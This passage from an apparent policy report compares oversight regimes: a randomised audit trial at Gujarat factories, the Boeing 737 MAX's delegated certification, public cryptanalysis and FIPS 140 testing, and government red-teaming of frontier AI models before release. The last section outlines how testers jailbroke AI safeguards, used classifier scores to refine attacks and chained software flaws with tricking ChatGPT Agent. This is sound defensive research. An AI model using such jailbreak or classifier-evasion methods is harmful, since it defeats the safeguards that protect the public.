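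The effects of required AI review would also be harder to measure. Thousands of companies file accounts, so researchers can compare those on either side of a size threshold. There are too few frontier AI developers for such a comparison. A size exemption could still produce useful evidence in a larger market, such as hiring software, if the regulator recorded the costs and faults of exempt vendors too.

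## Factory audits in Gujarat and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped American managers from choosing their company's auditor, but the company still pays the auditor. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped factories from either choosing or paying their auditors, and false reports fell by about 80 per cent. In American aircraft certification, by contrast, many of the people who check a new design for the regulator work for the manufacturer. That system has a long safety record, but it also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people.

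### How factories bought their audits

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, the plant hires and pays a private firm, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants in the sample had their utilities cut off at least once.

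*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and the board all said the audits produced unreliable information, even though the formal rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

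Audit prices suggested that many auditors were skipping some of the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. A plant that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for the full set of measurements, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

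### The trial

The researchers worked with the board on a trial covering 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The table is based on a comparison in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

| | Old system | New system |
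|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on accuracy | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

The colleges' staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants still audited under the old system, so the researchers could see how false the ordinary reports were.

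Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in repeat readings, 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. A made-up figure in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, to about 5 per cent. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

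Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the new system did more than attract better auditors.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so the researchers could use it to put different pollutants on one scale. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

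A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine because those plants had violated the limits before.

Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70 per cent of the board's responses were closure warnings or utility cut-offs. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10 per cent were. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to the owner of a slightly dirty plant. New York's bias-audit law sets no penalty for a bad result, so more honest auditors might change even less there.

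The new fee was about 21,000 rupees, or $420, higher than the old one. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the full cost at about $1,300 per plant, including the repeat readings and new pollution controls, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The cost estimate omits what plants spent to reduce pollution beyond buying equipment, and the benefit estimate uses a value per unit of pollution avoided that may not suit Gujarat. The central fund used money raised for the study, so the trial could not show how plants would react to a levy that paid for the audits.

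### Which change made auditors honest?

The trial measured the combined effect of four changes. Each plant under the new system had repeat readings and a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from the fund and, in the second year, bonuses for accuracy. Testing every combination would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few to give clear answers.

Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped just as the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

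The higher fee probably did little by itself, because an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Repeat readings also deter less if plants can still reward lenient auditors with more work, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. A government that copied only the central fund therefore could not count on an 80 per cent fall in false reports. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, random assignment would have prevented X from replacing the auditor that had criticised it, but it would not have ensured that the next auditor was careful.

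In 2015 the board began requiring random assignment of auditors throughout the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the board also adopted a predetermined fee. It is unclear whether the gains have lasted. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

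J-PAL expects similar reforms to work in other industries. They should transfer best to audits that a second team can repeat, such as calculating impact ratios from a fixed set of hiring records. It is harder to check an auditor's opinion on whether a company manages its risks well, since two honest experts may disagree. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business.

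### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before US airlines can fly it. The law lets the FAA delegate some of this work to qualified people outside government, and the agency has done so for decades. In 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority through the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Under this programme, a company runs a unit of its own employees who check designs for the FAA.

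Boeing's reviewers depend on the company even more than auditors depend on the clients who pay them, because angering Boeing may end a reviewer's career, while an auditor who loses one client still has others.

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1967 design, and Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down when nothing else was wrong.

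### What the FAA did not learn

Some of Boeing's delegated reviewers knew about these dangers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened to this information.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegated reviewers knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

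In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated reviewer agreed to the plan.

In 2015 a reviewer asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. The next year, a reviewer raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the reviewer did not report them to the FAA.

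In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, it got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Some of this was within the rules; Boeing had no duty to disclose the ten-second test, for example. Its reviewers also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

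The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

### Three official inquiries

The inquiries agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS, but they disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, described the FAA as captured by the industry. They cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

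The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that delegating a large share of certification work does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. For the 737 MAX, however, the FAA's Boeing office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft.

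The third inquiry was by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But that process did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models or ensure that Boeing's delegated reviewers were independent enough.

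Using only government reviewers might not have solved the problem. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### What the failure cost Boeing

The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021). Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. Both resulted from a dangerous product rather than from external review.

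Boeing had tried hard to avoid the cost of delay. In 2012 it cut 2,000 working hours from tests of the MAX's electronics to save money, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The crashes cost far more than these measures saved. But managers deciding in advance compare a certain delay with a disaster that will probably not happen, so even very large potential losses may not persuade them to accept closer review.

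### Foreign regulators and the 2020 law

Other countries' regulators had long treated the FAA as the leading authority on aircraft safety. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the international review's findings a blow to that position. Regulators in China, the European Union and Canada had already acted independently by grounding the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

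Foreign regulators were also directly involved in deciding how the MAX should return. Good Morning America reported that officials from Canada, Brazil and the European Union met American officials in London in September 2020 to review Boeing's proposed pilot training. Boeing had to satisfy several sceptical regulators instead of relying on the FAA's reputation. This is evidence of lost trust among experts, but it does not show how passengers felt about flying.

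Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which kept delegation but tried to protect the delegated reviewers. It lets the FAA impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on them, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million, a small sum for a company its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

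The Act also ordered an expert panel to review manufacturers' delegated units. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and made 53 recommendations in a report published by the FAA. Some interviewees, including delegated reviewers, still doubted that Boeing employees could report safety problems without retaliation.

### Why regulators delegate

Most aviation regulators delegate some of their work, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new aircraft best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Worldwide, about one in every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights had ended in a fatal crash.

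Flying has been very safe under delegation, but this record does not show that delegation made it safe, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed. The stronger form of delegation was only 12 years old when the FAA certified the MAX, so it cannot explain the safety of earlier decades. The evidence against delegation is also limited, because the House committee examined only Boeing's unit. A study of one failure cannot show how often delegated reviewers at other manufacturers caught faults and reported them.

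Boeing's reviewers had the expertise that delegation is supposed to provide. Years before the crashes, they asked about the single sensor and repeated activation, which an outsider who knew the design less well might not have done, but their warnings did not leave the company. Many of the Gujarat auditors, by contrast, had not even collected the evidence.

Gujarat's remedy would be hard to apply to aircraft, because a regulator could not expect a randomly chosen auditor to understand a new flight-control system. It could instead give the company's experts a protected way to report directly to the regulator's engineers, as the international review recommended. Some AI companies are trying another arrangement, in which evaluators employed by an outside organisation work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

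## Public scrutiny and required testing in cryptography

Cryptographers, who design the methods that keep data secret, publish their designs and invite strangers to attack them. This scrutiny has exposed weak designs before many people relied on them. By contrast, people outside Boeing had little chance of finding the dangers in the 737 MAX's software that engineers inside the company knew about. The US government also lets its agencies buy only cryptographic products that an accredited laboratory has tested. These tests catch programming mistakes, but they have also kept newer software out of government systems for more than a year.

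### Why designers publish everything except the key

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling data, and a key is the secret number needed to unscramble it. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. This also makes sense for commercial products, because an attacker can buy one and take it apart. An owner can replace a leaked key in seconds, but if security depends on a secret design and that design leaks, the maker has to replace every product.

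Knowing the design of a good cipher doesn't help an attacker much. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, has at least 2^128 possible keys. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, so an attacker needs a mathematical shortcut. Nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher has no such shortcut. The best evidence that none exists is that many capable people have looked for one and failed. Goldwasser therefore bases confidence in a system on its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption.

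### The AES contest

In 1997 NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement for an American cipher whose keys had become short enough to guess. It accepted 15 candidates. Rival teams and other researchers published attacks on them, and NIST cut the list to five. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year.

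AES has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model sped up the best attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800. But that version has only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attacker would need 2^105 chosen messages encrypted, which is far beyond anyone's means.

NIST puts the economic benefit of AES at $250 billion over 20 years, based on a study it commissioned, *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018). MeriTalk reports that the estimated benefits were 1,976 times the costs for the whole economy, or 29 times on the most conservative estimate.

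Most of the $250 billion is an extrapolation. *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Schneier, 2019) quotes the study as putting the benefits for its 169 survey respondents at $8.9 billion, against $127 million in costs to NIST. Bruce Schneier, who helped design one of the losing finalists, had earlier written that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess" the study's quality. The estimate also does not show what the open contest was worth, because it covers the whole AES programme, and a sound cipher chosen in private might have produced many of the same savings.

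### Candidates that failed in public

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break many of the systems that protect the internet. In 2016 NIST opened another contest to find "post-quantum" replacements. Two prominent candidates failed in 2022.

Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In February the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could recover a secret key for the smallest proposed version in a weekend. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a shared key, had just advanced to the contest's fourth round in July when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it. The attack could break SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single computer. Neither candidate had become a standard, so NIST could drop them without asking millions of users to replace anything.

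These failures also show that experts can overlook a fatal flaw for years, even when the design is public and they have good reason to attack it. Both schemes had survived more than four years in the contest, and the attack on SIKE drew on a theorem from 1997. A design that few people care about may get much less attention.

AI has made this kind of scrutiny faster. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK, a signature scheme, among the candidates that advanced in a later contest. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The computing would have cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices.

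The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the two larger versions remained impractical to attack. But Green (2026) points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that HAWK's main appeal was efficiency, and that restoring its strength would mean doubling its key size. He found it especially concerning that the attack combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

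Checking an AI's results can take longer than producing them. Claude found the faster attack on weakened AES in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to verify because they could run it against the smallest version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results, found with AI, about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from NIST's post-quantum contest. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The most prominent result was a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain lattices with extra structure, the kind these standards use.

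Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs far more computation than older attacks on the same standards, and those attacks are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions.

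The result matters mainly for how security grows with size. If designers strengthen a lattice system by enlarging its building blocks, the computation the new attack needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead gain strength by using more blocks of a fixed size. The panel expected the attack to improve but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten real systems. It advised users to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support and consider combining methods based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

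The panel asked AI companies to disclose which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Without a record of failed attacks, an outsider cannot tell whether a company broke one of the two systems it tested or one of fifty. Some New York employers created a similar problem by posting only their favorable bias audits.

### A published standard with a suspected back door

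Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will act on criticism of it. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking codes, had supplied it. The method used two constants, and the standard did not adequately explain where they came from.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could also have kept a matching secret number. Anyone with that number and a short stretch of the generator's output could predict the rest and work out users' keys. NIST left the method in its standard. In 2013 news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted a back door. NIST then told people to stop using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody has publicly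 proved that the NSA kept the secret number.

Outsiders found the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG about a year after it was published, but it kept its official approval for another six years. In the AES contest, rival teams wanted to expose each other's mistakes, and NIST could pick a different candidate. Dual_EC_DRBG had no such contest, and the agency that supplied it may have had an interest in weakening it.

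### How required testing works

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the software or physical devices within a product that encrypt data and handle keys. The United States and Canada jointly run the validation programme, which has more than 1,000 active certificates, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

As in a client-pays audit, the vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. The laboratory examines the design documents and source code, tests the module and checks that its algorithms give the right answers. It then sends a report to the government programme. Before issuing a certificate, officials review the report and send questions back to the laboratory and vendor until they are satisfied.

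NIST's fee for a new module in 2026 is $16,000 to $19,000, depending on the security level. The fee for the lowest level has doubled since October 2021. The laboratory and consultants usually cost far more. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the process can easily cost $200,000 or more, which would make NIST's fee less than a tenth of the total. Vendors can avoid much of this cost by building on someone else's validated module. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, recommends considering this to reduce delays too.

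### The government queue

Waiting for the government has often taken much longer than testing. In October 2025, Lawlor, whose company runs a testing laboratory, said testing took two to four months and the queue 13 to 15 months. The programme had about 15 staff for reports from 23 laboratories. It had tried issuing provisional certificates to reduce the backlog, but Lawlor said they had not shortened the wait much.

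An Amazon security module waited almost 11 months from May 2025 for its review to start, and the review took another seven weeks, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the module. An Intel module that joined the modules-in-process list in June 2025 waited about eight months and then spent three months in review, according to sec-certs.

The wait before review seems to have become much shorter. On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules, down from 236 in September 2025. Thirteen were awaiting review. Nine of these had reached that stage since late October, and the other four, all SK hynix storage products, had been there since 2025. This suggests most modules now wait weeks for a review to start.

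Certification can take months even after a quick start. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module with post-quantum algorithms on 19 May 2026 and expected approval by the end of the year. Six months later, SafeLogic was still resolving the reviewers' comments. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to speed up the programme by automating parts of it.

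Validation delays can leave customers less secure as well as reduce vendors' sales. OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library that many products use, added the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025 but received a certificate for a module containing them 19 months later, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). Browsers were already using post-quantum protection by then, but customers who needed validated products had few options. Hurst found that only 23 of 854 public validation records covered either algorithm in December 2026, when the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to switch immediately.

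### When a security patch invalidates the paperwork

A FIPS 140 certificate applies to a particular version of a module. If the vendor fixes a flaw, the fixed version has no certificate until the validation programme accepts the change. A customer may therefore have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a safer one that is not validated.

The programme offers a cheaper procedure for repairing flaws listed in CVE, the public database of known vulnerabilities. The government charges $2,500, and the laboratory charges separately for its work. Larger changes can require much more testing. Under the rules described by atsec (2020), a testing laboratory, a change that fit none of the limited categories made the product count as a new module, which needed full validation. Lawlor advises vendors to plan for security flaws throughout a certificate's usual five-year life.

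Customers faced a similar choice when certificates under an older edition of FIPS 140 lost their active status in September 2026. FedRAMP, which oversees the security of cloud services sold to federal agencies, left providers without an approved replacement to weigh the risks of keeping the old module against those of adopting the new one before it was certified. Either way, providers had to record the decision as an open vulnerability.

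### What laboratory tests catch

In the programme's early years, NIST reported that laboratories had discovered security flaws in 80 of 164 modules during testing, which vendors could fix before receiving a certificate. The figure does not show how many of the flaws vendors would have caught themselves, or whether validated products had fewer break-ins.

The tests can also miss serious faults. In 2013 the OpenSSL project disclosed that the version of Dual_EC_DRBG in its validated module did not work at all. The laboratory tests had not detected this, and apparently nobody had tried to use it. The project decided not to fix it, partly because changing the validated module would have been expensive and slow.

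A more damaging failure involved chips from Infineon. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Matúš Nemec and colleagues showed that Infineon's software created keys that attackers could break. Products containing the software had passed FIPS 140 validation and another security certification. Infineon had not published its method, so the researchers found the weakness by studying patterns in the keys. Estonia had to update or replace the security certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. Publishing the method might have exposed the problem earlier, although the case of SIKE shows that it might not have.

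Public contests and laboratory tests are therefore best at catching different faults. A contest can reveal a weak design, but a programmer may still make a mistake when turning a sound design into software. A laboratory can find that mistake, but it would normally pass software that correctly implements a bad standard, as it would have passed a working version of Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Does disclosure make vendors fix flaws?

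A vendor that learns privately of a flaw may delay the repair, because customers don't know they are at risk. Ashish Arora and three colleagues tested whether publicity affects this delay in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after disclosure, using records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, and the website SecurityFocus.

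Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 2 to 5 per cent, the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors responded faster than closed-source ones.

The study is observational, since nobody disclosed flaws at random. Researchers may publish sooner when a flaw is easy to fix or when attackers already know about it, which could make disclosure look more effective than it is. Faster patches do not prove that users are safer overall, because attackers learn about the flaw from the disclosure too. In a separate study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora and two co-authors found that patching a previously secret flaw led to a temporary spike in attacks. Attackers can learn about a flaw by studying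 the patch, and many users are slow to install it.

Security researchers usually compromise by telling the vendor about a flaw first and setting a deadline for publication. CERT normally allows 45 days. The deadline gives the vendor time to prepare a patch and a reason to finish it. Anthropic followed a similar practice with an attack on HAWK, sharing it with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and publishing it in late July.

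### What openness would cost an AI vendor

A company loses little by publishing a cipher. Its customers' keys remain secret, and it can still sell faster chips, more convenient software or better support than rivals that use the same cipher. IBM entered the AES contest even though entrants had to agree to let anyone use their design without paying royalties if it won. This is good evidence that vendors can stay in business without keeping everything confidential.

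The argument does not extend easily to an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for that training. The vendor also cannot make a stolen copy useless by changing the weights, as the owner of a leaked key can by changing the key. Vendors can instead give testers confidential access to a model, but the public then has to rely on the testers' judgement.

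An AI company could publish its testing methods at less commercial risk, but this may weaken the tests. Unlike a cipher, a model can be trained on published questions until its score no longer reflects its general ability. If testers also publish the details of a dangerous capability, such as a model's instructions for making a weapon, those details will remain available even after the developer corrects the model.

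Immediate publication is also a poor fit for flaws that nobody can repair quickly. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but were withholding their methods. These weaknesses are unrelated to the published lattice results. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US officials said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Replacing the affected systems will take time, and even the two companies do not expect to finish moving their own until the first half of 2027.

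Goldwasser supports careful disclosure in such cases but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the government would not say which encryption was weak, and warned that panic is an expensive way to make major upgrades. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) had to infer from the wording of official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. If that inference is wrong, companies that rely on it may replace the wrong systems first.

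## Outside testing of frontier AI models before release

The leading American AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret and decide who may test a model before it goes on sale. The main outside testers are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a few private organisations. In 2025 the government testers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products that the companies fixed, in one case within a business day. Most of what the public knows about those repairs comes from the two companies. In 2026 the US government drew up a framework for reviewing the most capable models for up to 30 days, but it had not published the terms by mid-October.

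### What the testers can see

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier models. It studies whether they could help with cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or manipulating people, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI, part of the US agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Participation in both programmes is voluntary.

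Private evaluators include Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Irregular, a company that has run a cybersecurity test on a Meta model. Most private assessments rely on public information and products already on sale. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who share more usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and that outsiders rarely see the terms. The developer can strongly influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

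Testers generally want to know what the model could do without safeguards, so developers often supply a version with them reduced or removed. Testers also want to know whether the safeguards on the finished product would stop someone from misusing it, so they look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of a single answer. Many safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and replies.

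In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers far more access than customers get. OpenAI shared prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also switched off its system for banning accounts so that the testers could keep attacking. Anthropic shared its list of known weaknesses and let the testers see its classifiers' scores as they worked. Testers can use these scores to tell whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding than the previous one.

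Testers report their findings to the developer first. Government testers have published some results; NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, for example, summarises a joint British and American test that the two governments made public after OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024. But the developer decides what to fix, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

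### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

The best-documented repair involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the agent worked, but it attacked the version already on sale. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

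CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of tricking the AI itself, and this attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The British institute worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers.

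By the end of testing, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start.

Both governments' teams also tested Anthropic's classifiers, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests or mislead the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one of these findings led the company to redesign the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

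| Testers | What they tested | Found before release? | Flaws reported | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent's security | No | 2 | Within one business day |
| UK institute | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Testing began before release | More than 12 reports | Not published |
| Both | Anthropic's classifiers | Some before, some after | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI could act so quickly partly because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and didn't need anyone's approval to change it. A vendor with a validated cryptographic module may have to choose between keeping its certificate and fixing the module.

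The two companies published their accounts on the same day, and both had an interest in appearing cooperative and secure. The testers have confirmed the outline of these accounts but added no figures of their own. The British AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* directs readers to the companies' posts and credits the access they gave. NIST refers to "concrete security improvements" made as a result of CAISI's work.

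Safeguards became harder to defeat over this period. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time needed to get round them rose from minutes to hours, although testers could still get round every system's safeguards. Outside testing may have contributed, but developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons.

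### Would the companies have found the flaws themselves?

Besides the British institute's testing, OpenAI's staff and outside partners spent more than 5,000 hours testing its safeguards against biological misuse, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The institute found more than a dozen problems, which suggests that its work added something, but OpenAI does not give the order of events. The institute may have reported some of the problems before much of the other testing, which might have caught them later.

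Finding the ChatGPT Agent flaws took an unusual mix of skills, because the attack combined ordinary software weaknesses with a weakness in the AI. Even CAISI's team, which included experts in both software security and AI, nearly dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a company team busy with a launch might have done so. But OpenAI can hire such experts too, and its own staff have at least as much access as outside reviewers.

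Some of the flaws might never have caused harm. OpenAI points out that the British testers could see confidential information and did not have to worry about being banned, so they found flaws that criminals would have had much more trouble finding. Fixing these flaws is still useful in case the information leaks, but it prevents less harm than one might expect from the number of reports.

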